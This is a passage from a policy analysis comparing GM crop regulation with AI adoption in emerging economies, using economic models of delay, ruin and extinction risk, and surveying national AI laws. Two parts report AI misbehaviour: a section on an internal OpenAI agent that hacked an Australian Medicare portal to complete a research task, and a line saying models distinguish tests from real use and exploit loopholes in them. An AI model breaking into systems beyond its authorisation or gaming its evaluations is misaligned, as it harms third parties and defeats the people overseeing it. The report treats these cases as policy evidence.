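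The case for delay is weaker if the country can partly undo adoption. If it could withdraw the technology in time to avoid half the damage, adopting now would be worth 6, and a one-year delay would need a 30 percent chance of detecting the harm to be worthwhile. Burkina Faso's cotton companies could withdraw GM seed, but Brazil's government could not.

A country can also learn by adopting on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms that can deploy AI fully, wait, or pay a limited cost for a pilot that teaches them something and leaves the later choice open. In the example, a tenth of the economy could adopt for a year and suffer its share of any damage. If this pilot has a 50 percent chance of revealing the harm, the plan is worth 4.9, compared with 3.3 for waiting and relying on laboratory work with a 20 percent chance. Bangladesh ran something like this pilot when it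 gave Bt brinjal to 20 farmers.

But a pilot detects only harm that appears on a small scale. Twenty farms could not have shown herbicide running into rivers or insects becoming resistant. Where such harms are the main worry, s stays near zero until many people use the technology, and it makes more sense to fund monitoring and ways to withdraw the technology than to delay longer.

A decision to wait also needs an end date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning from earlier work that postponing a decision preserves an option only if the decision-maker will have a meaningful choice later. India's moratorium on Bt brinjal had no end date, so it did not guarantee such a choice. In the example, the benefit shrinks with each year of delay while the possible damage stays at 60. If the country learns nothing for about 3.3 years, adoption is no longer worth the risk. A government that keeps waiting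 because it expects an answer next year will therefore end up refusing the technology without deciding to.

### How much irreversible harm is tolerable?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the irreversible damage a GM crop might do. Justus Wesseler and his colleagues therefore started from the benefits, which are better known, and calculated the largest irreversible cost that would still justify approval. They divided the crop's reversible net benefits by a "hurdle rate", then added its irreversible benefits, such as lasting health gains from less spraying. The hurdle rate is a number above one that rises with uncertainty, so the calculation accounts for the value of waiting.

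In *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens applied this to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet in the European Union. The ceiling on environmental cost was €50 to €212 per hectare per year, depending on the country, or 27 to 80 percent of the reversible benefits. They doubted that the actual cost would be that high.

Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007), in *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs*, did the same for GM maize and found a very small ceiling per citizen but a much larger one per farm. A ban would therefore be justified if each citizen would pay a small sum to keep the crop out, even though each farmer would lose a good deal. This helps explain why city voters and growers can sincerely disagree.

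In the worked example, a country that expects to learn nothing should adopt if the damage would be less than 90. If waiting a year would reveal the truth, it should adopt at once only when the damage would be less than 9. Someone still has to judge whether the real harm is likely to exceed the limit, which is feasible for weeds in a beet field but much harder for a disaster that has never happened.

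### Does the risk of ruin defeat the arithmetic?

Nassim Taleb, a former trader known for his writing on rare events, and four colleagues argued that calculations like these don't apply to some risks. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014), they distinguish harm from ruin, a loss from which a system can't recover, as when a gambler loses everything and can't keep playing.

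They argue first that small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. If each exposure carries a one in ten thousand risk, the chance of ruin is 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and over 99 percent after 50,000. Second, they treat ruin as infinitely bad because it is permanent. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

They apply this rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system. They exempt small-scale nuclear power because an accident would stay local. The rule does apply to GM crops, they argue, because the plants cross with wild relatives and a few engineered varieties cover huge areas. A good safety record doesn't reassure them, since a rare disaster wouldn't appear in the record until it happened. They reject the argument that GM crops are needed to prevent hunger, comparing it to urging people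 to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) was generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective. Biologists and doctors were harsher. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), would accept almost no risk of destroying civilisation, but would take a trillion-to-one chance of it in exchange for cheap, clean fusion power. He also thought Taleb's biology was wrong, because invasive species do far more damage than GM crops, yet ecosystems settle into a new state instead of collapsing. Refusing GM crops also means relying on other ways of growing food, which have risks too. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015) objects to treating GM crops as a single category. This is fair, because a Bt eggplant and a herbicide-tolerant grass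 pose quite different dangers.

Treating ruin as infinitely harmful causes a deeper problem. Refusing a technology also leaves some tiny chance of ruin, for instance from a plant disease that the technology would have stopped. If both choices have infinite expected harm, comparing them gives no answer. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, such as natural variations like those the planet has survived for three billion years. But then someone has to estimate which probabilities are small enough to ignore, and the rule was meant to make such estimates unnecessary.

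The argument about repeated exposure is sound, but it assumes that the risk doesn't shrink. If a technology has a 1 percent chance of causing ruin in its first year and that chance halves every year afterward, the total chance never exceeds 2 percent.

Assuming a very large but finite harm justifies most of the caution that Taleb and colleagues want. Suppose the damage in the worked example were a million units, or ten thousand years of national income. Refusing would then be right if the chance of harm were above about one in 100,000. For GM crops, nobody has described a plausible route to damage on that scale, and the harms researchers have found so far were regional. The point about safety records matters more for a technology that could cause such damage, because the evidence would arrive too late to use.

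### When a loss hurts more than a gain helps

So far the example has counted every unit of income equally, but losing most of a year's income hurts far more than an equal gain helps. Economists describe this with a utility function, which turns consumption into well-being, and measure its curvature with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being never passes a ceiling, however rich people become.

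Suppose the gain or the damage in the example arrives in a single year. National income is then 110 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1, an average of 103. With γ at 1, this gamble is as good as a certain income of 99.4, and with γ at 2, it is as good as a certain 93.6. Both are below the 100 the country already has, so it should refuse the technology even though it would raise average income by 3.

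If the country can spread the same totals over twenty years, gaining 0.5 or losing 3 a year, the gamble is worth 2.8 even with γ at 2. Curvature therefore matters most when damage comes all at once and a country can't borrow or insure against it. Poor countries are more often in that position, so they have reason to be more careful about severe harm that people survive, though poverty is a reason to be less careful about a risk of extinction.

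### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the model, each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ of extinction. The society should continue until v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ. As people get richer, v rises, because they value another year of life more and extra consumption less. For an average American, v is about 6, because official figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and consumption is about $40,000 a year.

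Jones assumes growth of 10 percent a year, which is deliberately generous, and a risk of 1 percent a year, which he says is made up. The society should then stop using the AI when v reaches 10. With γ at 1, v rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the society stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent, and the total extinction risk is 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, g/δ is only 5, and Americans should not use the AI at all.

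In a second version, the society faces the risk once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
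| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because well-being has a ceiling. Longer lives raise it a lot, because they directly offset a risk of death. In a simple version that counts future people equally, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies up to a 50 percent risk. By the same arithmetic, raising life expectancy from 65 to 70 years would justify a risk of about 7 percent, which few people would accept. Jones points out that in his models a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people think it is much worse.

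He also notes that people in the poorest countries would accept larger gambles, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By his formula, with γ at 2 and a risk of 1 percent a year, a country with a third of American consumption should run the AI for 15.5 years and accept a 14 percent chance of extinction, compared with 4 percent for Americans. If the risk is 2 percent a year, Americans should stop at once, but the poorer country should continue for more than nine years and accept a 17 percent chance of extinction.

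The formula fails for poorer countries. With γ at 2 and the American value of life, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average. Many people live on less than that and clearly don't think their lives are worse than death. The direction of Jones's result is believable, but nobody should use these figures to tell a low-income country how much risk to take.

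Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* also does not allow for waiting to make AI safer. Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses, and after correcting a coding error in August 2025, he found that a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

### The case for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) adds learning to the model. Each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology whose output grows faster than the old one's. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely.

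In one example, the chance that a new technology will cause a disaster starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology are unable to switch back. The damage is one to five times a sector's output. The estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. The best plan in this example is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and speed up later, reaching full adoption after about 40 years.

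In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, if the technology improves faster, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of total value, so a few years' delay matters less. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

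The timetable suits rich countries better than emerging economies. It assumes that the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the model works only if people discount the future at a higher rate than the new technology grows. In emerging economies too, though, adoption should be slower where the old technology is still improving quickly, so a country that can grow fast by spreading electricity, roads and existing machinery has less reason to adopt the new technology quickly.

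The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn more from early adoption, which would favour trying the technology in a few places. An emerging economy can learn from richer countries that adopt first, but it will learn little about harms that depend on local conditions.

Left to themselves, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that harms the public can be safe and profitable for the company. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use according to the damage each sector could cause. A simpler rule lets low-risk sectors choose when to adopt it and makes high-risk ones wait until a set date.

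### Harm that arrives whatever the country does

Jones's models, like Acemoglu and Lensman's, have one decision-maker who controls the technology. An emerging economy that buys advanced AI from abroad doesn't have that control. If a model built in another country helped someone start a pandemic, or its developers lost control of it, people could die in countries that had never used it.

If 95 percent of the expected harm in the worked example occurs whatever the country does, abstaining is worth −5.7 instead of 0, because the country gets no benefit and still bears 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 of the harm. Adopting is still worth 3. Even a year's delay that reveals the truth is worth only 8.1 − 5.7 = 2.4, because the country can avoid just a twentieth of the harm.

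Let k be the share of the harm that depends on the country's own decision. A delay is now worthwhile only if s × k exceeds 0.15 for each year of waiting. If k is 0.05, no test is good enough to justify a delay.

The result is quite different if every country waits together. Suppose a joint one-year delay reveals whether the technology is harmful, and every country drops it if it is. That plan is worth 8.1 to this country, compared with 3 if everyone goes ahead. With the same numbers, the country should adopt the technology at home rather than wait alone, but support a joint delay if it believes the testing would work. National use and worldwide development are separate decisions, so a small chance of global catastrophe is a poor reason to keep AI out of a country's clinics, but the country should still pay attention to how others build AI, even though it has little influence on that catastrophe.

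Countries that build the most advanced AI may face a similar trap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to build an AI that would give the winner a decisive advantage. A catastrophe would hit both, whoever caused it, so the expected harm to each rival is the same whether it races or holds back. Each one then goes ahead however large the catastrophe might be. This result assumes that holding back doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the rivals choose before the race begins and can settle on restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of winning. To slow the race, Tan proposes making developers liable for damage and giving the loser a share of the winner's gains.

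Countries face the same problem when deciding how much to spend on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of national income in the face of a death risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction and that spending could remove half of it. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8 percent of national income a year for ten years, even with no weight on future generations. Across millions of runs with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, but in a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also call for substantial and immediate increases in spending on AI safety.

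In Jones's model, spending anything is worthwhile only if effectiveness multiplied by willingness to pay exceeds one. In his main case the product is 3. If a country provides only a hundredth of the world's effort, its spending is about a hundredth as effective, so the product falls to 0.03. Acting alone, it should spend nothing on the worldwide risk, although it would gain if every country contributed.

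Spending on local protection is different, because the country gets most of the benefit itself. If an AI system controls part of its power grid, k is close to 1 for a failure of that system, and the original numbers apply, including the 15 percent threshold for delay. Most harms from GM crops were also local. India's choice about Bt brinjal, for example, mainly affected people in India. Other decisions about AI, such as hosting the data centres where a foreign company trains its most capable models, raise k because they give the country some control over the models' development.

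## How far is advanced AI like a GM crop?

Bangladesh was able to try Bt brinjal on 20 farms because the plants stayed in their fields and the government supplied the seedlings. Officials would learn less from a pilot of an AI model if a stronger model replaced it within months, and the pilot would not protect the country from a model running elsewhere. A lesson from GM crops therefore applies to AI only if the two technologies are alike in the respect that the lesson depends on.

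| Point | GM crops | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Seed companies, and public institutes in several developing countries | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| How it spreads | Through seed, one harvest at a time | Through a company's servers, or as downloaded weights |
| Can anyone recall it? | Yes, where one supplier controls the seed | Yes, if the model runs only on its developer's servers, but not once people have downloaded it |
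| How fast it changes | Two traits have dominated since 1996 | New leading models appear every few months |
| How well people can test it | A few known genes to check | A wide range of abilities, and models may act differently in tests |
| Who gains first | Farmers and seed companies | Users and developers |
| Worst harm | Regional damage | Possibly mass casualties, which have not happened |
| Does refusing it avoid the harm? | Mostly | Only in part |

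### Who builds it and who gains

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The Bangladeshi institute that bred Mahyco's gene into local brinjal could not build such a system, and neither could most governments.

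However, it could adapt one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the attractions of open-weight models, which users can run privately, adjust for particular tasks and keep using whatever the developer later decides. For an emerging economy, an open-weight model is therefore much like the Bt gene in Bangladesh, a foreign invention that local scientists can build on. A closed model, which users reach only through the developer's servers, is more like hybrid cotton seed, because users pay repeatedly and the seller can stop supplying it.

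GM crops mostly benefited farmers. European shoppers saw little difference in price or quality, so they lost almost nothing by refusing GM food. AI users notice the benefit themselves. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. They put usage at over half the population in some countries but probably under 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government that banned AI would hear complaints from people who already used it. Golden Rice drew no such complaints because the children it might have helped had never eaten it.

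Both technologies can also hurt people who don't use them. When GM seed increases other growers' harvests, a farmer without it gets a lower price for the same crop. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on total employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. If foreign clients replace outsourced office work with AI, countries that sell such work, like India and the Philippines, will lose income even without adopting AI themselves.

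### Change and testing

Insect resistance and herbicide tolerance are still the dominant GM traits thirty years after farmers first planted GM crops, so a product was still useful after a regulator spent four years assessing it. AI models change much faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models could barely beat the strategy video game Slay the Spire, but six months later won more than nine in ten games at its basic difficulty. If an AI regulator took the 150 days that Kenya's rules allow for a GM crop, the developer would often have replaced the model before the review ended.

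GM crops are also easier to test than AI models. Assessors know which genes the developer inserted, and a plant grows the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Assessors can also compare a GM crop with its familiar parent plant, but the closest equivalent for an AI model is the previous model, which people have used for only a few months.

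In one respect, AI is easier for a poor country to assess than a GM crop. A field trial in Iowa is little help in predicting how well a crop will resist stem borers in the Kenyan highlands, but a model's weights are the same in Nairobi as in London. If British testers find that a model can break into computer networks, Kenya doesn't need to repeat the work. Kenya still needs its own tests of how well the model serves Kenyans, because models perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

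### Saved seed and open-weight models

Brazil's smuggled soybeans could multiply only as fast as farmers harvested them, whereas anyone with a good connection can make an exact copy of an open-weight model in hours. Farmers needed only land to grow the soybeans, but running the best open-weight models takes expensive chips. Most people in poor countries would therefore use these models through a data centre. A government can regulate data centres on its own territory, but its citizens can also use ones abroad.

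The biggest difference between closed and open-weight models is that only closed models can be recalled. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, ban a user or fix a fault for everyone, much as Burkina Faso's cotton companies could hand out different seed. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, and users can then remove the safeguards. Unlike an escaped gene, which can die out with the plants that carry it, a downloaded model does not die out, although people may stop using it when better ones appear.

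Keeping the best models closed therefore protects other countries only until open-weight models catch up. Researchers have measured this delay in several ways. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. Mantell and Stewart, like AISI, compared hacking skills, which matter more for severe harm than general ability does.

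| Estimate | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability, average | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

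These figures change quickly. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew daily because no better open-weight model followed. In hacking, the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of their scores are based on only a few tests. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the strongest model in existence longer.

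A delay of three to seven months gives defenders some time to repair their systems, but a public hospital in a poor country may need much longer. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested what GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could do with security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. People who update their software late are the most exposed to this kind of attack.

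Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts these models, used one to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos has the stronger argument for countries with few security staff, although banning open-weight models there would not stop foreign criminals from using them.

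### A breach that began abroad

In June 2026 an AI agent that Australia had never approved broke into an Australian government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then hacked a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

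OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it on 19 September.

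The direct damage was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access. The government made the breach public later that month. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that the prime minister was angry about the delay.

Refusing to approve OpenAI's products would not have protected Australia, because the agent was not a product on sale. The incident resembles GM maize turning up in Mexican fields from imported grain, but grain has to cross a border where officials can inspect it. Better security on the portal and a duty on OpenAI to report the breach quickly would have helped. Australia could at least press the company for answers and have its own staff check the weakness within days, but a poorer country might have missed the email.

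Abstaining from AI protects a country from harms that arise where AI is used, such as bad medical advice in a clinic. The country's own defences matter more than its decision about adoption if a hacker or terrorist elsewhere uses AI to attack it.

### How good is the evidence of severe harm?

Nobody has documented an AI system causing mass casualties or permanently escaping human control. The case for expecting such harm rests on tests, smaller incidents and reasoning about what more capable models could do, and it is much stronger for some dangers than for others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reaches a similar view from test results, expert assessments and incident records up to August 2026, and judges that the pressure from these risks is growing.

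The evidence is strongest for hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent found 77 percent of the weaknesses in real software in one competition, and that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in their operations. They could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that was best at hacking in June, kept pace with a leading closed model for about eleven steps, then stalled. Well-defended networks would be harder to attack, but many networks in poor countries are not well defended.

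The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In the September 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold for new kinds of weapon. A company assessing its own product has the same conflict of interest as Mahyco had when it tested its own brinjal, so its admissions of danger are more believable than its reassurances.

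On the other side, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that practical skill was a real barrier in 2025, but a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and a weapon-maker might not be a novice. The models have also improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5, from April 2026, about 8 points above GPT-5, from August 2025, on its index, and the best score later rose from 169 in October 2026 to 174 in November. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative than arguing from the 2025 result.

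Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant ways. The Medicare breach shows that an agent may break into a computer to finish an ordinary task. Nobody noticed the breach for weeks, but that doesn't show that OpenAI could not have stopped the agent.

### If people were wrong about GM crops, are they wrong about AI?

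The history of GM crops gives little reason to expect that fears about AI will prove unfounded. Many people feared that GM food would make them ill, and no evidence of such illness has appeared. But pests and weeds did become resistant, as scientists had predicted. Even if every fear about GM crops had been mistaken, one case would be weak evidence about the next technology.

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence from one safe technology is. Suppose someone has no idea what share of feared technologies prove disastrous, and treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. They would then put the chance that the next one is a disaster at one half. If it turns out safe, the chance for the one after it falls to one third, under a rule worked out by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Someone who started at 10 percent, based on the equivalent of ten earlier cases, would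 move only to about 9 percent. The first person learns a lot from GM crops but should still be worried, while the second learns almost nothing.

The calculation also assumes that technologies are alike enough to count as repeated trials, but GM crops and AI differ on most points in the table. The conclusion about AI also depends on which technology is taken as the precedent, and CFCs would lead to the opposite one. Scientists warned in 1974 that these chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and the ozone hole discovered in 1985 proved them right.

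Expert opinion on AI also differs from expert opinion on GM crops. Much of the opposition to GM food came from campaigners outside biology and went against the findings of the major scientific bodies. With AI, some of the most prominent researchers are themselves worried, and the review that Bengio chaired treats severe harm as an open question. Experts can be wrong, but a government that dismissed fears about GM food because scientists did can't dismiss fears about AI for the same reason.

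### A safety record produced under regulation

GM crops' good record also came partly from the checks that critics of regulation want to relax. In the 1990s the American seed company Pioneer abandoned a soybean with a Brazil-nut gene after tests showed that it could set off nut allergies. If the company had sold it, the record would look worse. Nobody can observe what would have happened without testing, so the record can't show that testing was unnecessary.

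The history of GM crops offers some evidence about how much testing was enough. Americans have eaten GM food for decades under fairly light rules, and researchers have detected no harm from it. Farmers in Brazil and India grew GM crops illegally on millions of hectares, with no local assessment of the seed, and nobody has linked the harvest to food poisoning. But the smuggled soybeans carried a gene that American regulators had already reviewed. The evidence therefore favours light food-safety checks over Europe's long delays, but it doesn't support having no checks. Nor does it support light rules on herbicide use, which reviewers neglected and which may have killed infants in Brazil.

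AI's record has the same problem. No mass-casualty attack has followed the release of models that might help with biological weapons, but their developers had added safeguards. Open-weight models offer a partial test because users can remove the safeguards. If these models exceed the capability level at which developers of closed models became alarmed and no attack follows, the alarm was probably too early for that level. But this test is dangerous because few people want to make such weapons, so several years could pass without an attack before someone succeeded, and nobody could then withdraw the model.

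Experts missed some harms of GM crops, which shows that reviewers can concentrate on the most frightening possibility and overlook damage from ordinary use. It doesn't show that AI must be dangerous, either. For AI, companion apps may be one source of such damage. They have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Neither effect would show up in a test for weapons knowledge.

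### GM protests as a model for AI protests

When protests against advanced AI began in 2023, some participants looked to Europe's campaigns against GM crops in the late 1990s for proof that a small movement could beat a rich industry. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, activists destroyed test plots, and the number of field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

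The European movement against GM crops benefited from luck and political allies. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made people uneasy about food and biology, although neither involved GM crops. Green parties were in several governments, and individual countries could block approvals for the whole European Union. Campaigners also talked less about the probability of harm than about companies forcing an unwanted product on the public. AI activists who admire the movement's success suggest copying its emphasis on injustice and finding allies such as artists whose work developers have used without consent.

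The comparison between advanced AI and GM crops has limits. GM crops mattered little to military or diplomatic rivalry, while governments see AI as a source of national power. Supermarkets could remove GM food from most people's diets, but retailers have no such control over AI models that people download. People who already find AI useful would lose more by giving it up than shoppers lost by refusing GM tomato paste. A lasting halt to AI would probably also need an international agreement, whereas European countries could keep GM crops out of their own fields without one.

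Other people who worry about AI think the GM campaign is a bad model because they believe it was wrong about the science and kept useful crops from people. Some say that politicians see AI much as their predecessors saw railways, as something a country needs to compete, and that popular protest can't change that. They prefer the campaign against CFCs, in which scientists identified the danger and public pressure followed. Activists reply that the early bans on CFCs needed public campaigns as well as scientists. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, compares AI with electricity and printing in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), and argues that attempts to hold back such technologies eventually fail. But they can last a long time, since the Ottoman Empire had no printing press of its own until 1727, and Europe has grown almost no GM crops for 25 years.

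For an emerging economy, CFCs are a more useful precedent than GM crops for harm that crosses borders. No country acting alone could protect its ozone layer by giving up spray cans, just as none can shut out an AI-assisted pandemic by banning chatbots at home. But chemical companies had substitutes to sell by the late 1980s, which made a treaty easier to accept, while AI developers have no comparable substitute for their most capable models.

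## What have emerging economies decided about AI so far?

Emerging economies have written more AI strategies than AI laws. Vietnam has gone furthest, with an AI law that took effect in March 2026. Brazil's bill has been in the lower house of Congress since 2025, and India is reconsidering its decision to do without a law. Several African and Asian governments have published non-binding plans. The table is current to late 2026, except that the details for Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia date from April 2026 and those for Kenya, Nigeria and the African Union from 2025 or earlier.

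| Country or body | Instrument | Legal force | Who enforces it | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law, in force since 1 March 2026 | Binding | Ministry of Science and Technology | Checks on high-risk systems and a power to recall them, but no separate rules for the most capable models |
| Brazil | Bill, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | None yet | A national system that a second bill would create | Would ban systems that choose and attack targets by themselves |
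| India | Guidelines, November 2025 | None | Sector regulators, under existing laws | Names loss of control and attacks on infrastructure, and advises human oversight |
| Bangladesh | Policy, early 2026 | None yet | Seven proposed bodies | Would require impact assessments for high-risk systems |
| Kenya | Strategy for 2025–2030 | None | Courts and existing regulators | No binding rule |
| Nigeria | Strategy, 2025 | None | Courts and existing regulators | No binding rule |
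| Ghana | Strategy, approved by cabinet in February 2026 | None | A planned office that does not exist yet | No binding rule |
| Rwanda | Policy, April 2023 | None | A planned office that has not opened | No binding rule |
| Indonesia | Strategy, 2020 | None | A planned ethics council that does not exist yet | No binding rule |
| African Union | Continental strategy, 2024 | None | Member governments | No binding rule |

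### Vietnam's law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the country's AI law on 10 December 2025. According to the English text published by the government's news service (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), companies classify their own AI systems as high, medium or low risk before offering them, and must notify the science ministry of any that are medium or high risk. A high-risk system is one that could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, or national security.

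High-risk systems need a "conformity assessment" before anyone puts them into service, to check that the provider manages the risks, keeps technical records and lets people intervene. An outside body assesses the systems on a special list, and providers may assess the others themselves, much as Mahyco supplied safety data on its own brinjal. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reports that the government named 46 high-risk systems in July 2026.

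Companies must report serious incidents, which include significant harm to life and the disruption of information systems that matter to national security. After such an incident, officials can order a company to suspend or recall its AI system. These powers are strong on paper, but most are untested. AI systems already running in March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

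Vietnam's AI law mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should develop. A chatbot that could help a hacker might fit the law's broad definition of high risk, but the criteria mainly concern the sector, the number of users and the system's likely effects. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* reports that only systems on an official list need the assessment, so the list matters more than the definition.

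Vietnam's lawmakers also dropped a proposal for an independent national AI committee and gave the lead to the science ministry. The ministry is also encouraging foreign companies to invest more in Vietnamese AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment* (2026). Agriculture ministries similarly both promoted and regulated GM crops when they oversaw the early approvals.

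### India changes its mind

In 2024 India's IT ministry told technology companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement when the industry objected. The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, describes the episode in *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025).

In July 2025 India's IT ministry appointed a committee to write AI guidelines, which came out that November. The committee concluded in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that existing laws covered many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It preferred voluntary commitments, which regulators could make compulsory later.

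The committee considered severe harms, listing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control of AI systems among the risks. It advised keeping a person in charge of critical decisions and using automatic cut-offs where machines act too fast for people to follow, as in high-speed trading. It also proposed a national database to which companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties.

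In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, stated that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the guidelines have no legal force, so a bank that deploys a risky system will be stopped only if the central bank has the power to do so and uses it.

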